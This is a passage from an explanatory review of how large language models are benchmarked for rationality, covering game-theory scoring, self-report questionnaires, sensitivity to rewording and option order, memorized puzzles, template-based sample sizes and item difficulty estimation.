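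GPT-4o also scored higher than people in decision-making (0.69 against 0.55) and economics (0.74 against 0.56), but lower in game theory (0.67 against 0.72). None of the models is recent.

The human scores come from earlier publications. In game theory, the models' averages cover six games, but the human average covers only five because the team had no human score for the auction. Zhou and colleagues write that only Google's text-bison beat people, with 0.78 against 0.72, but their chart also shows DeepSeek-V2.5 ahead of people, at 0.74. Without the auction, text-bison's average falls to 0.73, barely above the human average.

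### Asking a model to describe itself

GPT-4o scored 0.72 for need for cognition, a self-reported measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking, compared with 0.89 for people, but it solved all the trick questions. ChatGLM2-6B, the smallest model, solved none of them, but it scored a perfect 1.00 for rationality on a questionnaire about its own decision style, compared with 0.66 for people. A model can fill in such a questionnaire without making any decisions, and its answers may only reflect how people write about themselves or how its developers trained it to present itself.

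Zhou and colleagues also seem to have misread some of the self-descriptions. They write that nearly all the models are more intuitive than people on one questionnaire, but that most are less intuitive on another. In their charts, a higher score always means more rational and therefore less intuitive. Most models score below people on both questionnaires, so the "less intuitive" finding appears to be backwards.

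Other researchers have compared models' self-descriptions with their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that self-reported traits were stable but did not consistently predict what models did in five tasks. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), higher self-ratings on several traits went with less of the corresponding behaviour.

The cause might be that psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 statements about things language models do, such as adding unsolicited disclaimers. Twenty-five models rated the statements 30 times, and 151 people rated 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour. The correlation between the self-descriptions and the human ratings averaged only 0.09, though it was 0.40 for verbosity.

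Even a good match between a model's self-description and its behavior in a task can be misleading if both are in the same conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) points out that the model may be acting in line with what it has just written about itself.

In cognitive science, the models still lead people when the five of 17 tests that rely on self-description are left out. DeepSeek-V3's score rises from 0.79 to 0.82, and people's falls from 0.58 to 0.56. In psychology, however, every test relies on self-description. On the tests of emotional control and need for cognition, text-davinci-003, a 2022 model, had the highest average (0.92), while GPT-4 scored 0.63, the same as people. This is partly because the scoring treats hiding one's emotions as rational.

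The economics questionnaires give higher scores to models that describe themselves as cautious. But one test offers an even chance of winning $80 or losing $50, which is worth $15 on average, and turning it down counts as loss aversion and lowers the score. To do well on both, a model has to say that it avoids risks and also accept this bet, though the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require neither.

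### When defection counts as rational

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Zhou and colleagues had copies of the same model play each other for these points, with the model's own points listed first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 40, 40 | 12, 50 |
| Model defects | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

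In a single round, defecting earns more than cooperating whether the other player cooperates (50 points instead of 40) or defects (25 instead of 12), so a player who wants to maximize its own points should defect.

Both players should defect in the last of the ten rounds, because there is no later round in which to punish them. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they should defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A model's score is therefore the share of rounds in which it defects.

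This argument fails if no round is certain to be the last. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Defecting now gains 10 points (50 − 40) but costs 15 points (40 − 25) in every later round. If the chance of another round is always δ, a player can expect δ / (1 − δ) more rounds, so cooperating pays if

15 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 10

which holds when δ is at least 0.4. There is thus a sound theoretical reason to expect defection in the finite game and to allow cooperation in an infinite one.

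It does not fully justify the scores, though. Both players always defecting is an equilibrium in the infinite game too, because defection is the best reply to someone who always defects. The team scores this game by the players' combined earnings. That total is a reasonable goal for a group, but it doesn't show whether each player chose well.

The finite game has a different problem, because defecting throughout is best only against an opponent who does the same. Against an opponent who starts by cooperating and then copies the model's previous move, always defecting earns 50 + 9 × 25 = 275 points. Cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round earns 9 × 40 + 50 = 410, but scores only 0.1 for rationality. The sample prompts describe the opponent as human, and people defected in only 64% of rounds in the human data, so it is reasonable to expect some cooperation.

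#### What the models were told

Nobody can play an infinite game, so researchers usually stop after a random number of rounds. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), for example, each round after the 200th had a 75% chance of being followed by another. Zhou and colleagues do not explain how they presented infinite repetition to the models.

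The wording matters because a model cannot work backwards from the last round if it does not know which round is last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) originally judged cooperation in a 15-round game by the always-defect standard. A corrected version dropped that standard because the models had not known how long the game would last.

#### One habit, two opposite scores

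| | People | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite game (share of defections) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Infinite game (joint earnings) | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.14 |

DeepSeek-V2.5 had the highest score of any model in the finite game and the lowest in the infinite one, probably because it behaved similarly in both. The scores for joint earnings appear to run from 0 for constant mutual defection to 1 for constant mutual cooperation. If so, DeepSeek cooperated in 13% of rounds in the finite game and 14–18% in the infinite one, while GPT-4 went from 49% to at least 63%. GPT-4's change is in the direction that theory recommends, and is better evidence of strategic reasoning than either score alone.

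Other experiments have looked for such changes directly. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the chance that the game would end after each round. Gemini became more ruthless as that chance rose, and it always defected when the chance was 75%. OpenAI's model became more forgiving as the chance rose from 10% to 25%. In the ten-round games of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), some models cooperated more than 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Others cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, compared with 10–20% for people.

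Reasoning can also raise one kind of score and lower the other. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o cooperated less when it reasoned step by step in a public goods game, where contributions to a common pot benefit everyone but cost the contributor. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models contributed less than other models and earned less in total. Contributing less is more rational by the standard that Zhou and colleagues use for game theory, but lower joint earnings are less rational by their collective standard.

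Across the models tested, scores in game theory correlate at −0.33 with scores in the cooperation and coordination games, so an overall average partly cancels them out. The other part of collective rationality is how accurately groups of models answer exam questions, whether or not discussion helped. This accuracy correlates at 0.97 with scores on the reasoning and thinking-style tests in cognitive science, so it adds little to what those tests measure. An overall score therefore mixes general ability, self-description and two opposing standards for cooperation. Psychologists dispute whether even people's scores on such tests reflect a single trait.

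### Choosing like people and choosing well

Zhou and colleagues intend their benchmark both for people who use models as assistants and for people who use them to simulate human behaviour. These uses call for different results, and a model that imitated people faithfully would lose points on the benchmark. GPT-4o's perfect score on the trick questions is welcome in an assistant, but it makes the model a poor stand-in for survey participants, who get about a fifth of them right. The prompts also mix the two aims by telling a model to act as a human player and to maximize its earnings.

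*(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) tested seven models on tasks from cognitive psychology and found that the models' wrong answers often differed from the usual human errors.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, examined whether models and people choose for the same reasons. They used a theory by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, which explains choices in two steps. Suppose you are buying jam. You first categorize the purchase, as a treat or a staple, by comparing the setting with past purchases. The category then determines how much attention you pay to quality and price:

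value = α_Q × quality − α_P × price

In a farm shop, jam seems like a treat, so α_Q rises relative to α_P and you are more likely to choose the expensive jar. The theory predicts changes in both your choices and your sensitivity to price and quality.

For the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five versions of each of 100 products, with rising prices and quality. A model had to recommend the standard or the premium version to a shopper. Ten kinds of cue, in five pairs, suggested either a treat or a practical purchase. The team also varied the prices and descriptions, producing about 140,000 questions, and tested 12 models on them.

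All the models chose the premium version more often after a treat cue than after a practical one, on average more than twice as often. The theory predicts that a treat cue makes people less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, but both changes appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue type, close to the 25% expected if the direction of each change were random. All the models favoured low prices and high quality, so they were not choosing erratically. Their choices shifted as people's do, but apparently not for the reason the theory gives.

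The evidence for the categorization step was better. The team showed models eight other shopping problems before an ordinary question. When all eight contained treat cues, the models chose the premium version 74% of the time, compared with 49% when all eight contained practical cues. No people answered these questions, so the comparison with people relies on the theory and earlier experiments.

The experiment does not show whether the models chose well. One pair of cues differs only in whether the shopper pays with a gift card or from a bank account, and the shopper keeps any unspent money either way. This should not affect the choice, but the gift card made premium choices 36% more common. In another pair, one shopper is considering an upgrade and the other wants a replacement "without overpaying". A good assistant should give them different advice. According to the appendix, the cues never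 mention price or quality, but several do.

Greater capability did not reliably reduce the effect of the cues. Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive to them as the 4B version, but the larger Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than smaller ones. Reasoning increased the effect in two of the four Qwen models. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may be inferring what the user wants, which could explain why the frontier models were the most sensitive. Responding to the gift card would be a fault if the model is supposed to ignore it, but useful if the shopper wants to save money.

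## How much scores move when the wording or the domain changes

In the shopping questions, mentioning a gift card changed what the models recommended. Benchmark makers can also add details like this by accident when they produce new versions of a question just to have more of them. A model's score may then depend on which versions it happened to get.

The benchmarks described so far make new versions in five main ways. Suppose the original item asks whether to finish a half-built factory:

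| Change | Example | What a different answer may reveal | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | $400,000 left to pay becomes $413,750 | the model remembered the original answer | the arithmetic is harder |
| Objects and names | the factory becomes a bridge | the model reacts to particular words | a bridge has uses that a factory lacks |
| Domain | the factory becomes a drug trial | the skill works only in familiar settings | more than money is at stake |
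| Speaker | "I" becomes "she" | the advice depends on who needs it | people may want different things |
| Option order | A and B trade places | the model favours a position | the model's answers vary anyway |

Score changes are easiest to interpret after reordering, because the content of the question stays the same. They are hardest to interpret after a change of domain, as results on STEER's medical questions and STEER-ME's technology markets show.

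*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) writes the same amounts in different notations. Because stable answers can still be wrong, it counts problems that a model gets consistently wrong separately from those on which its answers change.

### GSM-Symbolic and its successors

Much of the debate about reworded questions goes back to a test of school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, into templates with gaps for names and numbers. They made 50 versions of each and tested 25 models. Of these, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, perhaps because the originals had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The researchers conjectured that the models were imitating reasoning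 steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

They also found it striking that scores varied so much across the 50 sets of 100 questions, with a gap between the best and worst set of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But a pupil with a one-in-five chance of getting each question wrong would show a gap of about 18 points across 50 such sets. Random mistakes alone could therefore produce gaps of this size, so the variation is evidence only that the models made mistakes, which their average scores already showed.

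The drop from the original questions to the new ones is better evidence, but it is less general than it first seemed. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and once they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. One model, phi-2, had no significant drop when it wrote a short program to do the calculation, so its problem was probably arithmetic.

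With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. All 20 models are also small and old, but the point about larger numbers applies to any benchmark that fills gaps in its questions at random. If $45 becomes $4,518.27, a lower score may have nothing to do with how the model handles risk.

#### Irrelevant details

The largest drop in accuracy came from adding a clause that should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered one model's accuracy by more than 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Sunk-cost questions similarly include a detail that should not affect the answer, the money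 already spent.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus wrote 945 new ones. Accuracy again fell sharply. GPT-5.5 then checked each clause and judged only 117 (12%) irrelevant. It accepted, for example, a discount for buying at least 50 items when the customer was buying fewer, but rejected a clause in which three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three. On those 117 questions, the drop was between zero and two points, too small to distinguish from chance.

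A model may tend to approve clauses that models find easy to ignore, so this check could have removed some fair but difficult questions. However, the drop also disappeared when Opus did the checking, and Opus kept 36% of the clauses. The two checkers often disagreed, which shows that it is hard to write a detail that clearly doesn't matter. People who write paired bias tests have the same difficulty with the details they add.

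The way researchers run a test can also produce low scores. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), Ni reports that GPT-5.4 scored 96.8% on GSM-Symbolic and Claude Opus 4.6 only 75.7%. Yet Opus scored 85.5% on a harder version with an extra step in each problem, so it probably lost marks on the easier one for some reason other than its arithmetic, such as the format of its answers. Gemini 3 scored 26.4% with minimal reasoning and 78.2% with extended reasoning.

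### Prompt format and rewording

Early studies found that formatting alone could change a score substantially. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Sclar and colleagues saw differences of up to 76 percentage points in LLaMA-2-13B from subtle changes to prompt format. GPT-3.5's median spread was 6.4 points.

Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 differently worded prompts for each. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when a program chose the answer by comparing the probabilities Gemma-2 gave to the options. When another model judged Gemma-2's written answers instead, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 points to 0.5. (The paper gives the range under this scoring as 17 points, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation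 and may be a misprint for 1.7.) The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

A benchmark's average can stay stable while individual answers change, because the changes largely cancel out. They still matter to someone who asks a single question. When people checked a sample of the answers, the verdict changed at least once across the 12 prompts on 27% of the questions.

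*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings of each problem. Phi-4 answered 93.4% of the GSM8K problems correctly in their original wording. It answered 99.2% correctly in at least one wording, but only 38.2% correctly in every wording.

The 38.2% partly reflects the number of rewordings. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each version right, and its errors are independent, it will get an original and 20 rewordings all right only 0.95²¹ ≈ 34% of the time. In practice, errors cluster on the harder problems, so this calculation doesn't fully explain the figure. Even so, one cannot compare worst-case scores from benchmarks with different numbers of versions. *LPDS* (2026) goes further and searches each template for the versions most likely to make a model fail. This is useful for finding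 weaknesses but doesn't estimate how often a user would encounter them.

The results for each type of rewording don't have this problem. Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 11.7% for adding blank space. The most harmful rewordings were largely the same across models. Giving the problem to a character such as an artist or a farmer was among the more harmful changes, although it changed none of the quantities.

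Strict answer matching cannot explain these losses, because Thakur and colleagues also had a model judge the answers. But some rewordings may have changed the problem. In their main example, the task is to find the total thickness of four books. The reworded version is a series of smaller questions, which the paper prints in shortened form without any of the thicknesses. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which was correct if the full version also left them out. Another model had approved the rewordings, and Thakur and colleagues acknowledge not checking its judgments against people's.

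Rewording the answer options can also change scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) paraphrased the correct and wrong options separately, and concluded that many apparent errors came from how the options were phrased. Frontier models were also sensitive to the phrasing. A benchmark whose correct options all have a similar style could therefore reward a model for recognizing that style.

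### The same problem in another domain

There is less evidence on how changing the domain affects current models. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) gave three GPT and three Claude models the same logical task in formal terms and in a scientific setting. Claude Opus 4.8 solved every formal case and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 92%, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each solved 73%. But the scientific setting affected the Claude models more, on average, than the GPT models. So the model that scores best in one setting is not necessarily the one whose performance holds up best in another.

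The cause is unclear, because the two families differ in training and capability as well as in how they respond to the setting. A scientific story may also lead a model to use what it knows about the subject, as the technology questions in STEER-ME did. A fair test of how changing the domain affects answers to the factory item would state every relevant fact in both settings, including what the decision maker wants. Otherwise, a model that is more cautious about a drug trial than about a factory may be responding to the difference in stakes.

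### The order of the options

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU knowledge test, with the correct answer moved to A in every question, then to B, C and D. A model unaffected by position would score the same each time. The table shows the gap between each model's scores at its best and worst positions, in percentage points. The first two columns of results are for English.

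| Model | Answering directly | Thinking step by step | Step by step, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Larger models generally had smaller gaps, and asking a model to think step by step usually narrowed its gap. Solved examples in the prompt could widen the gap a lot. With five examples and no written reasoning, it was 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Li and colleagues call reasoning models nearly immune to position, but their multiple-choice evidence comes from two DeepSeek models.

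The position of the answer options probably affects scores on rationality benchmarks more than scores on MMLU. MMLU questions have a right answer, which limits the influence of position. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments, position decided the choice most often when the options were about equally attractive.

*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models that write multiple-choice questions tend to put the correct answer in particular positions. In mathematics, most of them favoured A. A tested model that also favoured A would get some questions right because of that preference. Benchmark makers need to shuffle the options to prevent this.

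### Puzzles the model has seen before

Reordering or rewording a famous question can also show whether a model remembers it. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as the one about lily pads that double every day. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) used variations on these puzzles, including one about a growing colony of bats. The largest GPT-3 models gave the tempting answer 70–90% of the time, compared with 55% for people. ChatGPT models did far better. GPT-4o's perfect score on such puzzles in *Rationality Check!* could reflect careful reasoning, familiarity with the trick, or both.

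A well-known puzzle about probability describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. People must say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

*A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) includes a version of the Linda problem that asks whether Bob, an environmentalist, is more likely to work for a renewable energy company, or to work for one and also belong to an environmental group. Besides the names, this version changes how much the extra detail matters. The feminist detail makes its option more tempting because Linda doesn't sound like a bank teller, but Bob already sounds like someone who would work in renewable energy, so the extra detail adds less. The options are also in reverse order. Any of these differences could explain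 why a model gets one version right and the other wrong. *Meaningless is better* (2024) made a more targeted change by replacing the suggestive words with meaningless strings, and models' performance improved.

Altered puzzles tell us most when the change makes the remembered answer wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse than people on the altered versions, often because they repeated the familiar solution.

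*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) connects such errors to memory more directly. It pairs each riddle with a similar question that has a plain, literal answer. To test for memorization, the researchers gave models the first 40% of each riddle and checked whether they could complete it almost word for word. Some models could do so for up to 43% of the riddles. Stronger memorization of a riddle was associated with 43% higher odds of solving the original and 24% lower odds of solving its literal counterpart, whereas greater general ability would have raised both. Of the nine models tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to a literal reading when it should have.

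*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) turns this kind of comparison into a score:

memorization = accuracy on known puzzles × share of solved puzzles that the model fails after a small change

A model that solves 90% of the known puzzles and fails 40% of those after a change scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. But a model with no memory of the puzzles would also score above zero, unless it was always right or always wrong. For example, if it had an 80% chance of solving each puzzle, old or altered, it would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. One therefore needs a comparison with puzzles the model has never seen.

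A model can still recognize a puzzle when only its numbers change. If the lily pads cover the lake in 62 days instead of 48, it can subtract one from the new number without considering how the patch grows. One could test whether it understands the problem by making the patch grow by the same *area* every day, so that it covers half the lake after 31 days. An equivalent test for sunk costs would describe a project that is worth finishing. Even these tests become less informative if developers train models on many examples of both versions, although a model that has learned to tell them apart has learned something useful.

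### Why 1,000 items can count as 64

Items from the same template are not independent evidence. A model that misunderstands the story about the factory will probably misunderstand it however much the factory costs to finish. Statisticians measure this dependence with a within-template correlation, ρ. It is 0 if a model's results on two items from one template are no more alike than its results on two items from different templates, and 1 if the model always gets all the items from a template right or all of them wrong.

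Suppose a benchmark has 20 templates with 50 items each, and ρ is 0.3. Each item then shares some of its information with the 49 others from its template. To find out how many unrelated items would be equally informative, one divides the total by

1 + (items per template − 1) × ρ = 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7

The 1,000 items give about as much information as 1,000 / 15.7 ≈ 64 unrelated ones. If a model scores 70%, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points. The correct margin is √15.7 ≈ 4 times as wide, or about 11 points. Another model that scores 75% would look clearly better under the first margin but not under the second.

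Adding more items per template barely helps, while adding templates helps a great deal:

| Templates | Items per template | Total items | Equivalent unrelated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 66 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |

The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the true value will differ between benchmarks and models, but the effect is large enough to matter for the benchmarks in this field. STEER has about 500 items per element, from 10 to 40 templates. With 20 templates and the same correlation, the margin for 500 items would grow from 4 points to about 11.5. Malberg and colleagues have 1,000 tests for each bias, all from one pair of templates. As evidence about anchoring in general, their 1,000 anchoring tests would be worth only about three unrelated tests. They are far more informative about the one anchoring question that their templates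 pose, since the wider margin applies only to conclusions about templates outside the benchmark.

Dividing the standard deviation of a model's scores on the individual templates by the square root of the number of templates gives the standard error without requiring ρ. In the example, the 20 template scores would have a standard deviation of about 26 points, so the standard error would be 5.7 and the margin again about 11. The same calculation can compare two models, using the difference between their scores on each template. This margin is often narrower, because a hard template usually lowers both scores.

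Miller explained how to apply such corrections to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for applying them, the corrected standard errors can be more than three times the uncorrected ones. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* applied the same principle by resampling its 100 templates rather than its 1,000 individual questions.

### When a model takes its own test

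In STEER, STEER-ME and the work of Malberg and colleagues, the model that wrote the questions was also tested on them. It might answer more accurately when questions use its own phrasing, or it might tend to write about situations it handles well.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that writing a machine translation test and grading the answers each gave a model an advantage. When a model did both, it ranked itself first, and this held for each model. Instructions to write varied texts did not remove the advantage, but more diverse source texts reduced it.

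This result probably exaggerates the danger for multiple-choice benchmarks, because a program checks the answers against a key and no model has to judge their quality. In STEER-ME, a program also computes the key. But if a model writes the key, the key may contain that model's mistakes, and the model would then get credit for repeating them.

To measure the advantage, one can have several models write tests and give every test to every model, as *Silencer* (2025) does. Suppose two models get these scores:

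| | Test written by X | Test written by Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 70% |
| Model Y | 72% | 74% |

X leads Y by 8 points on its own test and trails by 4 on Y's. If the tests differed only in difficulty, X's lead would be about the same on both. The 12-point change in the lead is the sum of both models' advantages on their own tests, an average of 6 points each. Averaged over both tests, X leads by 2 points, which is a fairer estimate of the difference between the models.

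In a smaller check of this kind for STEER-ME, Raman and colleagues replaced questions with ones written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and neither model's score changed significantly. But the check covered only three elements and could have missed a modest advantage. Even a small advantage would matter for STEER, where GPT-4 Turbo led GPT-3.5 Turbo by only two points. A simpler precaution is to leave the model that wrote the questions out of the ranking, although closely related models might share some of its advantage.

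## How difficulty is set and whether the levels hold

A model's average score on a benchmark depends on what share of the items are hard. Suppose two models both get 95% of the easy items right, but one gets 60% of the hard items right and the other 30%. On a test with nine easy items for every hard one, they score 91.5% and 88.5%. With equal numbers of each, they score 77.5% and 62.5%.

There are three main ways to control difficulty:

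| Source of the level | Known before testing? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The makers' judgment, as in STEER's 13 grades | yes | models may find different things hard than people do |
| The structure of the problem | yes | more parts do not always make a problem harder |
| Models' answers | no | the estimate depends on which models answered |

### One decision in five stages

Suppose you sell ice cream from a van and want to earn as much as possible on average.

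1. *One gamble.* A fair offers you $45 for the day. The beach brings in $100 if it is sunny and nothing if it rains, and the chance of sun is 50%. The beach averages $50, so you should go there.
2. *Two gambles.* The fair now brings in $60 with a probability of 30% and $40 otherwise, an average of $46. The beach is still better, but finding that out takes more arithmetic.
3. *Two steps.* The fair pays a certain $55. If it rains at the beach, you can drive to the station and earn $20 there. The beach is now worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $20 = $60. Someone who overlooked the second step would value it at $50 and choose the fair.
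4. *A known rival.* Another van is at the beach, and each of you sets a price. The table below shows your earnings. If the rival charges $3, you should charge $2.
5. *An unknown rival.* You have to set your price without knowing the rival's. The rival faces the same table and also wants to earn as much as possible.

| Your price | Rival charges $4 | Rival charges $3 | Rival charges $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
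| $4 | $200 | $80 | $40 |
| $3 | $240 | $150 | $60 |
| $2 | $180 | $160 | $100 |

In the last stage, $4 earns less than $3 whatever the rival charges, so neither of you should charge $4. Once $4 is ruled out, $2 earns more than $3 whether the rival charges $2 or $3, so you should both charge $2. You can rule out $3 only if you expect the rival to have ruled out $4, because $3 earns more than $2 against a rival who charges $4.

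### More structure is not always harder

The number of options is a poor guide to a game's difficulty. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on solved games with two or three options per player. The model solved about 1% of random games with 12 options each, even with four attempts per game. But it solved 95% of 12-option games made by adding nine options to a three-option game, when the added options could be removed by repeatedly eliminating dominated options. When the same small games were surrounded with random payoffs instead, it solved 6%.

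Larger games can be easier. When payoffs were drawn from a bell curve, playing every option equally often was good enough in 33% of games with eight options and in all games with 20.

A choice between gambles can also become harder without having more outcomes. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), a theory of human choice, measures ease of comparison as the difference in expected utility divided by how dissimilar the two gambles are. If the chooser is risk-neutral, this ratio is 0.1 for a sure $45 against a 50% chance of $100, and 0.6 if the sure amount is $20. It reaches 1 when one option is at least as good as the other whatever happens.

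Another approach is to require more steps of reasoning about the opponent. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) varies the number of steps from one to ten. In one of its games, two players each request between 50 and 70 points and receive what they request. Requesting exactly 2 less than the opponent earns a bonus of 24, and exactly 1 less earns 8. A player who ignores the opponent requests 70. The best reply to 70 is 68, the best reply to 68 is 66, and so on down to 50, so each request in this sequence corresponds to a different depth of reasoning.

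The prompts included how deeply the opponent reasoned. Qwen 3.6 27B chose the right number in 91% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 49%, but Sonnet was within one step in 99%. It worked out each best reply correctly but stopped one step short. These errors began at the fifth level, where the prompts also switched from describing the opponent in words to giving its level as a number, so the change in wording, rather than the depth, may have caused them.

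When the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves, they still scored at least 80% in this game, but below 3% in a game about dividing 20 points. The past moves were also much noisier evidence in the second game. Under the formula that generated them, an opponent one step deep makes its best move about 95% of the time in the first game and about 41% of the time in the second.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates new betting games at a chosen level of complexity. The paper measures 50 of these games on five scales by simulating simple players, so the levels do not depend on how language models perform. One scale is how much the best move depends on what happens later in the game. The strongest of 12 models led the weakest by 1.8 chips per game in the third of games lowest on this scale, and by 5.0 in the highest third. But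 the gap shrank in games where the best move depended more on who the opponent was, so not every kind of complexity separates models better.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each item together. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model has a 50% chance on an item whose difficulty equals its ability. With a = 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. With a = 2, the chances are 88% and 12%.

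None of these values is known at the start, so a program looks for the ones that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. An item that only strong models solve gets a high b, and a model that solves such items gets a high θ. For multiple-choice items, one can add a guessing rate. With four options, this raises the 27% to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.27, or about 45%.

A simpler version gives every item the same discrimination. If every model answers every item, it ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates. It is more useful when different models answer different items, because an item that half of the strong models miss is harder than one that half of the weak models miss.

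Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the simpler version to check difficulty labels based on human judgment. They collected the answers of more than 4,000 models to each of six tests of mathematics, science and reasoning. On most of the tests, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to school grade, expert ratings or question length. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on one mathematics test and −0.08 on another. The estimates held up well on newer models, which did worse as the estimated difficulty rose.

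None of these tests is about decisions, but the result is a good reason to check STEER's grades against models' answers. GPT-4 Turbo's scores fell as the grade rose, though different grades often contain different elements, so the fall may reflect which skills Raman and colleagues put in each grade.

Estimated difficulties can also reveal gaps in a benchmark. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 25 benchmarks, none of them about rationality. In eight, at least a tenth of the range between the easiest and hardest item contained no items, so a model could improve within that empty part without raising its score. The paper's program, BenchFill, has a language model rewrite existing items until one has a difficulty near the middle of a gap. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks shrank the three largest gaps by about a third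 on average.

For most of the benchmarks, the team estimated difficulty from only 12 models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates from tens or even hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large groups of people. Using the formula for rationality benchmarks would raise two further problems. It treats answers to different items as independent once ability is known, which is doubtful for items from the same template. It also assumes a single ability, although ignoring sunk costs and finding a Nash equilibrium may have little in common.

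### Choosing items to suit the model

If a model is almost certain to get an item right, its answer reveals little about its ability. The information from one answer is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. With a = 1, this is 0.25 when P is 50% and 0.09 when P is 90%, so 50 items of the first kind are about as informative as 139 of the second.

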